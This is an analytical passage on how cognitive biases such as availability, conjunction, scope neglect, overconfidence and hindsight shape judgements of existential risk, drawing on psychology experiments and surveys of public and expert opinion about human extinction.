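Even with the right incentives, people would have to judge how large a danger is, and psychologists have found many situations in which they judge badly. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that AI could end humanity, applied these findings to catastrophes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He noted that there was no experimental literature yet on the psychology of existential risk, so he had to extrapolate from studies of birds, floods and trivia questions. He also wrote that psychologists had already tested the obvious objections and found the results robust, but in the 2010s large replication projects failed to reproduce some well-known psychological findings. It therefore matters both how well supported each result is and whether it applies to an event nobody has seen.

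### Ease of recall

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether R appears more often as the first letter of English words or as the third. Most chose the first, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park", but R is more common in third place.

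In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found similar errors in how people judged causes of death. People thought accidents killed as many people as disease, but disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. A follow-up study in 1979 counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. People's errors correlated strongly with the coverage (0.85 and 0.89).

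Anyone who is unsure and guesses near the middle of the range will overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, so this pattern in people's estimates doesn't need a special explanation. The correlation between their errors and newspaper coverage is better evidence for the availability heuristic, although it can't prove that the coverage caused the errors.

Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened. His closest evidence comes from flood plains, where many residents refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. Robert Kates concluded in 1962 that they seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Later research found that dams and levees make floods rarer but raise the average yearly damage. For example, a town might have a $10 million flood every five years, an average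 of $2 million a year. If a levee cuts this to one flood every 50 years, but people build behind it until a flood costs $200 million, the average doubles to $4 million a year, even though most residents may feel safer.

Many people have watched the world end in films, which makes extinction different from a record flood. Yudkowsky argued that people recall such films as if they were historical cases, and he called this "generalization from fictional evidence". Consistent with this, people in the newspaper study overestimated the rare causes of death that they often read about. The lack of precedent may therefore lower people's estimates of the risk from an unfamiliar danger, such as mirror bacteria, while films may raise their estimates for a robot uprising.

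### Detailed stories

The conjunction fallacy occurs when added detail makes a story seem more probable. In a famous demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman told 88 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89 per cent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

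The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". A 1983 experiment avoided that ambiguity by using a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each of 125 students chose a sequence and could win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green to the front of that sequence, and 65 per cent chose it. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it can't appear unless the shorter one does too. Starting from any given roll, the shorter sequence has a 0.82 per cent chance of appearing and the longer one 0.55 per cent.

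The wording of the question still matters. Tversky and Kahneman also found that far fewer people made the mistake when asked how many of 100 people fitted each description.

Professional forecasters also make the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. At a forecasting congress, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher answers. Each group saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Someone who reads a single scenario about AI likewise has no simpler version to compare it with.

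People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent events each have a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all of them happen is only 48 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 52 per cent. This bias carries over fairly directly to existential risk, because it concerns how people combine probabilities and doesn't depend on past cases. Yudkowsky pointed out that extinction could happen in several ways, including some that nobody has foreseen. A specific scenario in which an AI system escapes and takes over requires many things to happen together. Someone can therefore overestimate the probability of that scenario while underestimating the total probability of extinction.

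An argument that humanity is safe can also depend on several things all going right. If humanity is safe only if five independent safeguards all work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all five work is 59 per cent.

Carlsmith warns that splitting a risk into steps can make the estimate too low. His warning is consistent with the previous point because it concerns analysts who multiply probabilities, not readers who form one overall impression of a story.

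### What the bird study measured

Scope neglect is the tendency to value a problem with little regard for its size. In the best-known example, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed shoppers at two malls near Atlanta about migrating birds that die in ponds of waste oil. Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Here the question was how much more a household would pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with nets. (Yudkowsky describes the payment as a tax increase.)

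The shoppers filled in 1,205 questionnaires, and each shopper saw only one of three numbers of birds. After the researchers removed protest answers, outliers and other unusable replies, 855 answers remained.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's birds, as described | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | $187 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | $132 |
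| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | $166 |

These means are imprecise because individual answers varied so much. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between the first and last rows runs from −$21 to +$37. Desvousges and colleagues fitted two kinds of statistical model. In one, people would pay an estimated $123 to save 200,000 birds and about $80 to save either smaller number, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. People may therefore have valued saving the largest number somewhat more than the smallest, but nothing like 100 times as much.

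Researchers dispute whether the survey measured values at all, and the dispute began when a lawsuit was expected. Exxon paid for the study after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, though Kevin Boyle, a co-author, later wrote that the company had put no pressure on the team. The team concluded that such surveys were not reliable enough to set damages for harm to parts of nature that people don't use themselves. The state of Alaska had funded its own survey, which estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill, according to Carson (2012), who worked on it.

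Kahneman argued that people who answer such questions are expressing moral satisfaction in supporting a good cause. If so, $80 measures how strongly someone feels about birds dying in oil, rather than a price per bird multiplied by the number of birds.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blamed survey design instead. Respondents may take a vaguely described benefit as a symbol of a larger one, or doubt that anyone will deliver it. They may also think in different units from the researcher. This last objection seems to apply to the bird survey, since "much less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent" both sound small. Boyle added that shoppers who saw only one number could not compare it with others, as they could in a market.

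Carson also re-examined a study that Yudkowsky cites, in which Toronto residents would supposedly pay only slightly more to clean up all of Ontario's lakes than to clean up those in one small area. Carson worked out from the published graph that they would pay about 50 per cent more.

Experiments suggest that the number of people helped has a weak effect on how much people donate. In a 2013 study by Hsee and colleagues, people offered about $15 to help one child and $18 to help twenty, which the researchers treated as no real difference. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, ran two replications and found a large difference in one and a smaller difference in the other. Hsee's remedy was to ask people what they would give to one child before asking what they would give to the group. Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) extended this technique in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*,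 but called their work an "unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity".

A survey about deaths from chlorinated drinking water is closer to existential risk. When the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths per 1,000 people a year, the average amount people said they would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Limited incomes explain some of this, because a proportional increase would have raised the average to about $2,300. Nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for catastrophes, but if it did, people would pay less than three times as much to prevent 8 billion deaths as to prevent 80 million.

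Scope neglect affects how much people care about a catastrophe, not how likely they think it is. It differs from the person-affecting view that never being born harms nobody, because that view is a considered moral position rather than a failure to scale concern with the number of people affected.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained some unknown quantity, such as American egg production. The true value fell outside 426 of the 1,000 ranges, when it should have fallen outside about 20. They asked another group for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, and 38 per cent of the true values still fell outside the range.

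Experts made similar mistakes in their own fields. Seven leading geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the actual height, but none of the ranges did. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers thought, and their errors independent, all seven would miss less than once in 100 tries.

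Many experiments have found that people are overconfident. A 1982 review covered 34 experiments by 23 researchers, and overconfidence was by far the strongest result. There are exceptions, where people are underconfident. In one study, 24 people were choosing between two job offers. On average they gave a 66 per cent chance to the offer they thought they would take, and 23 of them took it.

Practice with feedback improves people's estimates. In one experiment, people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure contained the true values, and training cut the share of values falling outside them from 34 to 19 per cent. People who forecast extinction get no such feedback, so there is little reason to expect their forecasts to be better than answers to factual questions about things like eggs. Yudkowsky used one of his own forecasts as an example. He had once given a 90 per cent chance that people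 would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and later called this "complete gibberish".

Overconfidence pushes estimates towards the extremes. In an experiment on causes of death, when people put the odds that they were right at a million to one or more, they were right only 90 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky suggested that when an expert says "a million to one" without hard data or a precise model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1, though he warned that this conversion was not exact.

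That would be far too pessimistic as a general rule. Participants in the experiment had to say which of two causes of death was more common, so a guess would have been right half the time. Their error rate doesn't measure how often a disaster happens after an expert calls it almost impossible. If someone invented 1,000 absurd ways for the world to end and an expert put the odds against each at a million to one, the 20-to-1 rule would imply that about 48 of them were real.

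The experiments justify wider ranges. They also make a claimed risk of one in a billion look too low and a claimed risk of 99 per cent look too high. They don't show whether an estimate in between should be raised or lowered.

### Hindsight and successful prevention

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth gave five groups of students an account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. They told four of the groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and did not tell the fifth. Each of the four groups gave the ending it had been told a much higher probability than any other group did, even though at most one ending could be true.

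A 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski used a real lawsuit over a city's failure to hire anyone to watch a drawbridge. Among people given only the information the city had beforehand, 76 per cent thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions. Among people also told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent found the city negligent. In a third group, who were warned about hindsight bias, 56 per cent still found the city negligent.

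Nobody will look back on human extinction, so hindsight bias can affect estimates of it only through events that people survived. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, and in retrospect that outcome may seem inevitable. After a disaster, the same bias makes people think the warning signs were obvious, and they prepare too narrowly for a repeat. Yudkowsky's example is the American ban on box-cutters in aircraft after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

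A related problem, the preparedness paradox, is that successful prevention can look unnecessary. In the late 1990s companies and governments spent heavily on correcting software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the work had been a waste. The writer Nassim Taleb, whom Yudkowsky quotes, observed that the cost of such measures is easy to calculate, but it is hard to tell whether they worked or nothing would have happened anyway.

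Bayes' theorem shows what people should conclude from a year without disaster. Suppose that a danger, if real, has a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster this year, and that precautions would remove it completely. Without precautions, a quiet year has an 80 per cent chance if the danger is real and a 100 per cent chance if it is imaginary, so it is weak evidence that the danger is imaginary. With precautions, a quiet year is certain in both cases, so it gives no evidence about whether the danger was real. For the same reason, officials who cite a quiet year as proof that their programme worked are mistaken.

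### Lucky escapes

A near miss can make people feel safer. The decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley call this near-miss bias, and have found that people often treat a near miss much like a success. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because a rubber O-ring seal stiffened in the cold. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but those flights had landed safely.

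Some fall in perceived risk after a harmless fault is reasonable. If a type of fault leads to disaster either half of the time or a tenth of the time, and both rates are equally credible at first, the chance of disaster from the next fault is 30 per cent. After one harmless fault, that estimate should drop to 24 per cent. Lowering it much further would be a mistake, as would ignoring what the fault reveals about how often such faults occur.

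Dillon and Tinsley later found, with Matthew Cronin, that people take more risks after a near miss if they think of it as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions if they think of it as a disaster that almost happened. This makes the bias hard to apply to nuclear near misses, because the two accounts of the Soviet submarine in 1962 suggest opposite interpretations.

Hindsight also makes it too easy to say that managers should have acted on the damaged seals, because we know about the explosion that followed. Yudkowsky pointed out that, without hindsight, they would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than dealing with the seals alone.

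### Which way the biases push

| Bias | Likely effect on judgements of existential risk |
|---|---|
| Availability | Lowers estimates for dangers without precedent, raises them for dangers familiar from films and news |
| Conjunction fallacy | Raises estimates for a detailed scenario, or confidence in a detailed reassurance |
| Underestimating "at least one of several" | Lowers the estimate of total risk |
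| Scope neglect | Leaves the probability alone but makes concern too small for the stakes |
| Overconfidence | Makes low estimates too low, high ones too high and all ranges too narrow |
| Hindsight bias | Usually lowers estimates, since past survival looks inevitable |
| Preparedness paradox | Lowers estimates after prevention has worked |
| Near-miss bias | Lowers estimates if people see the escape as a success |

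The table doesn't show whether people underestimate existential risk overall. It has more rows for biases that lower estimates of risk than for biases that raise them, but that count depends on which biases someone lists, and one strong effect could outweigh several weak ones. The sizes of the errors found in experiments don't settle the question either, because they were in dollars, rankings and the width of ranges, which don't convert into a correction to a probability.

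One person's answers can show both of these opposite effects. Someone might give a 3 per cent chance to a vivid account of AI killing everyone this century, but only a 2 per cent chance to human extinction from all causes in the same period. At least one of those figures must be wrong. An organiser who asks for both can point out the contradiction, but can't tell from the answers alone whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

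### Calling an opponent biased

Yudkowsky used these biases to explain why so few people work on existential risk. People may not recall any past extinction, for example, or may assume the world will be saved because it is in films. A sceptic could use the same biases to explain why some people worry so much, by pointing to detailed stories, memorable films and overconfident predictions. Both explanations could be partly true, and neither shows how large the risk is.

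Yudkowsky warned that learning about biases can make people worse at changing their minds if they look for errors only in their opponents' reasoning. He cited experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge on students' views about gun control and affirmative action. Reading a balanced set of arguments made the students' views more extreme, and those who knew more about politics were more prone to bias because they could raise more objections to arguments they disliked.

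If someone is biased, their opinion deserves less weight, but their bias is not evidence for the opposite view. Suppose an expert has a 90 per cent chance of calling a technology dangerous if it is dangerous, and an 80 per cent chance if it is safe. The expert's warning should then raise the odds of danger by a factor of 1.125, which makes it very weak evidence, but still evidence of danger rather than safety.

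A charge of bias is most useful when it leads to a claim that people can check. Critics who think the detail in Carlsmith's argument makes it too persuasive can say which of his six steps has too high a probability, and why. If they think the superforecasters underrate the risk of extinction because it has never happened, they can describe a route to it that the forecasters overlooked. People can then argue about AI, pathogens or weapons, where evidence can settle at least part of the dispute.

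## How people judge human extinction, and biases among researchers

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but far fewer think it would be much worse than a catastrophe that some people survived. Derek Parfit expected this when he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He predicted that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only extinction ends humanity's future.

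Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the deaths in the survivable one to 80 per cent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and most put no catastrophe first and extinction last. The researchers asked this group which step was worse, from no deaths to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to everyone, and counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

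Other participants answered altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third version added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died, and in a fourth, survivors would live in a utopia without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
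|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| People die, with a reminder about the future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| People die, and survivors reach utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The largest sample was 1,251 British participants, and the smallest was 71 people devoted to the cause. Every altered version raised the share, though the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the United States. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the long-term consequences.

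The utopia version is hard to interpret because it changed several things at once. It described a wonderful future, but it also stated that humanity would recover fully from losing 80 per cent of its people and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

### Bias or a difference in values

With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent would cause 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction would add another 1.6 billion. Someone who cares only about those deaths should think that the first 6.4 billion are four times as bad as the last 1.6 billion. This view is consistent, and many people may hold something like it. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

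Failing to see extinction as uniquely bad is a bias only if people overlook something they would themselves consider relevant. The effect of the reminder suggests that many did, since it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad in both countries, although it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to hold this view. But among those who read the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed, and the experiment does not show that they were mistaken.

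Some of them may have doubted that humanity would recover. Suppose that the future is worth as much as $F$ billion present lives, and that humanity has a probability $r$ of recovering from the loss of 80 per cent of its people. The step from no deaths to 80 per cent then costs $6.4 + (1-r)F$, and the step from there to extinction costs $1.6 + rF$. The step to extinction is worse only if

$$(2r-1)F > 4.8$$

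If humanity is certain to recover after 80 per cent of people die, the future only has to be worth more than 4.8 billion present lives for the deaths of the remaining 20 per cent to be the greater loss. But if the chance of recovery is below one half, the deaths of the first 80 per cent are the greater loss, however valuable the future is. So someone who cares enormously about future generations could still judge the first loss to be greater, although that answer seems to ignore those generations.

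### How likely the public thinks extinction is

The public's estimates of extinction risk are not especially low. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of Americans in 2022 and 2024 and of Chinese people in 2023. The median estimate for the next hundred years or so was 5 per cent in both American samples and 15 per cent in the Chinese one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave 6 per cent.

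In two surveys from the 2000s, a slight majority thought humanity would never go extinct, and most of the others thought it would last at least another 500 years. Those answers are compatible with the newer ones, because someone who thinks extinction will probably never happen can still give it a 5 per cent chance this century. The form of the question may matter more. Coleman and colleagues asked for percentages, and the survey of college graduates had shown that estimates can be much lower when people answer in odds.

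The priority people give to preventing extinction also depends on how they are asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about it alone, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that it should be society's highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Opinions also varied more on extinction than on any of the other seven issues.

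Ranking extinction sixth isn't obviously irrational. A 5 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths in a century equals an expected 4 million deaths a year, on average. That is more than three times the number killed on the world's roads each year, but much less than the roughly 60 million who die from all causes. Someone who counts only people alive today might reasonably put extinction above car crashes and below healthcare.

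Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Many researchers would set a far lower threshold, but the public is not necessarily mistaken. The right threshold depends on the value of future lives and on how much of the risk anyone can remove, and the question specified neither.

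### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, people can watch the damage grow and learn from experience to cooperate. The legal scholar Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that societies neglect rare catastrophes for a different reason, which is that they get no such experience. He attributes the neglect to three causes:

- Unavailability: people can't easily picture an event that has never happened to them.
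- Mass numbing: people feel less for each victim when the number of victims is very large.
- Underdeterrence: the threat of punishment doesn't restrain anyone if nobody would be left to punish them.

In surveys, the public's estimates of extinction risk are similar to or higher than experts'. This gives little support to the idea that people think extinction is improbable because they have no examples to recall. Films may make it easier to imagine. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours judged that poll respondents worried too much about extinction from climate change and asteroids, both of which feature in disaster films. The lack of real examples might still make people feel less urgency about a risk that they call likely.

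No experiment has directly tested mass numbing on a catastrophe of this size. Parfit's comparison doesn't test it, because people would judge the first 6.4 billion deaths worse than the last 1.6 billion whether they were numbed or felt equally strongly about every death. A better test would compare equal steps, from no deaths to half of humanity and from half to everyone. Numbing would make the first step feel worse, while someone who simply counted deaths would call the two equal. The existing evidence comes from scope neglect in smaller cases, such as donations and water safety.

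Underdeterrence concerns incentives, so it depends less on experiments. Anyone who causes extinction also dies, which is a severe punishment, but their own death deters them no more from risking extinction than from risking a fatal car crash. At $10 million per statistical life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs the person who takes the risk $10. It would cost the world $80 billion if everyone valued their life at that figure.

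Wiener also claims that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about vivid dangers such as plane crashes. The evidence doesn't support this claim for judgements of probability. The gap in values is much larger. Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad, compared with about a fifth of the public.

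Wiener argues that the best reason to act early is that people can't learn from such a catastrophe, rather than that its probability is uncertain. He also warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. One proposed example is a system for deflecting asteroids, which could also be used to steer one towards the Earth. titotal thinks such an attack is very unlikely, because it would need many people willing to kill billions, and because hitting the Earth is harder than missing it.

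### Biases among people who study extinction

Researchers can also judge badly, and Bostrom raised one possible reason in his 2002 paper, which he called good-story bias. If people learn about the future mainly from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. Sudden extinction without warning would make a dull film, so people may dismiss it even if it is more probable than a robot war that human heroes win. Bostrom thought that correcting for this bias would lead people to give dull risks more weight and might raise their estimate of the total risk, but he offered no measurements of the bias.

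Cremer and Kemp make almost the opposite criticism of researchers. They argue that the field favours speculative dangers, such as hostile AI, because there is a more complete story about how these would kill everyone. They say climate change gets less attention because it has no such story, despite having far more data. Both criticisms could be right, since people can overrate a detailed scenario while underrating the total risk.

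A simpler problem is selection, since the field's estimates depend on who joins it. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed students consider joining, of whom 900 put the risk at 1 per cent and 100 put it at 20 per cent. If half of the students with the higher estimate join and only one in fifty of the others does, the field will have 50 members who put the risk at 20 per cent and 18 who put it at 1 per cent. Its median estimate will be 20 per cent, although the median among all 1,000 students was 1 per cent.

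The best evidence of selection concerns values, and it is limited. Schubert and colleagues used a newsletter and social media groups to find 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. These people, who were not necessarily researchers, differed from the public. But the study doesn't show whether they took up the cause because they already thought extinction uniquely bad or came to think so after reading the arguments.

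A small community can also mistake repetition for independent agreement. titotal imagines a prominent researcher who guesses that mirror bacteria have a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity. Others start from that number when they make their own estimates, and 5 per cent comes to seem moderate. If nine out of ten estimates are copies of the first, all ten provide little more evidence than one. Cremer and Kemp note that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. But researchers are far from agreeing on numbers, as the spread of the AI experts' answers in the tournament showed.

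Modesty can distort estimates too. In another of titotal's examples, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5 per cent, because a lower number would seem overconfident. Geologists put it at about 1 in 14,000, so his estimate is about 700 times too high.

### Money and motives

Much of the field's money comes from a few very rich people in the technology industry. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had made $196 million in grants for work on risks from AI, though not all of that work was about existential risk. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk, who has since founded an AI company. Some donors also hold advisory positions at the institutes.

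Researchers who depend on such grants have a reason to conclude that the danger is serious. titotal adds that AI safety researchers may prefer to believe that they are saving humanity rather than fixing software. Developers have a reason to call their products safe, but they may also gain from calling them dangerous if that makes them sound powerful or leads to rules that burden competitors. Critics could accuse Carlsmith of either motive, since he has worked for both a funder and a developer.

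People who dismiss existential risk may also have motives for doing so. titotal mentions the ostrich effect (avoiding information that might be distressing) and normalcy bias (assuming that the future will resemble the present). Bostrom thought that so few academics had studied existential risk partly because they were reluctant to take up a depressing subject. These explanations for neglect are plausible, but the surveys show little sign of outright denial. About three-quarters of the American and Chinese respondents put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent or more, and 92 per cent of one American sample thought humanity could do something to reduce it.

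### The record of failed predictions

Critics can also point to many predicted disasters that did not happen. The American preacher William Miller persuaded thousands of people that Christ would return by October 1844. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might ruin harvests in southern Asia, but the smoke did not rise high enough.

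If someone was nearly certain that humanity would end by a given date, humanity's survival is strong evidence against their view. This follows from Thomas's argument about survival, and it holds even though the record was bound to contain only failed predictions of extinction, since nobody could have recorded a correct one.

Past failures are evidence against confident predictions of extinction. If 50 people confidently predicted extinction and all were wrong, the rule of three would put the success rate of such predictions below 6 per cent. That would be a good reason to distrust the next person who is certain of extinction, but almost no reason to reject an estimate of 6 per cent, because an outcome with that probability usually doesn't happen.

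The failed predictions also differ in how relevant they are to present warnings. Miller relied on scripture, so his mistake is no evidence about engineered pathogens. Sagan's mistake is more relevant, because a nuclear winter also requires smoke to rise high into the atmosphere. Warnings about survivable disasters are a fairer test than predictions of extinction, because someone would be left to record the successes. Some of these warnings have been right, such as those experts gave of a pandemic before COVID-19.

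In 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, because someone might release self-replicating robots the size of bacteria. Nobody has built such robots, and Ord's estimates in 2020 put AI first. The change in ranking is a reason to doubt that anyone can rank future technologies reliably. Bostrom also thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he gave no date, so he has not been proved wrong.

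### Attempts to correct the biases

Training improves forecasts of ordinary events. In tournaments that Tetlock and his colleagues ran for American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, about an hour's instruction in probability made forecasters roughly a tenth more accurate. Most of the questions they forecast resolved within a year or so, but nobody can measure whether the same instruction improves forecasts of extinction.

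Coleman and colleagues tested whether two exercises changed people's views about extinction. In the first experiment, with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about extinction. The comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But it did not significantly change how participants then weighed preventing extinction against issues such as healthcare (on a scale from −3 to +3, the averages were 0.64 with the comparison and 0.54 without it).

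The other experiment had 568 American participants, some of whom spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. Most of them understood the lesson, but it didn't change their priorities or their thresholds. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent. More careful thinking might explain the drop, but so might the lesson's examples, which included an unlikely volcanic eruption. Nobody knows the true risk, so we can't tell whether the lower estimate is more accurate.

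The untrained group in this experiment averaged −0.68 on the priority scale, so it favoured the other issues, whereas the comparable group in the city experiment slightly favoured preventing extinction. This difference is much larger than the effect of either exercise. Participants in the city experiment had just imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it struck, so the earlier questions may have influenced their priorities more than reasoning about probability did.

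Structured disagreement about existential risk was tested directly in the 2022 tournament, where few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Cremer and Kemp would instead bring a wider range of people into the field, including through citizens' assemblies. In support, they report that people who deliberate about a danger such as climate change often become more concerned about it, but greater concern doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Since the public's estimates of extinction risk are already close to the experts', an assembly would probably change the field's priorities more than its risk estimates.

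Outside review has had clearer successes. In 2002 Bostrom complained that the safety of hazardous physics experiments often depended on the integrity of researchers who wanted them to go ahead. He proposed a public watchdog with the power to commission reviews in advance. Kent's correction to the accelerator figures is an example of what such reviewers can find, and anyone can check it without waiting for a catastrophe. Many estimates of the risk from AI can't be reviewed in this way because they aren't based on a calculation.
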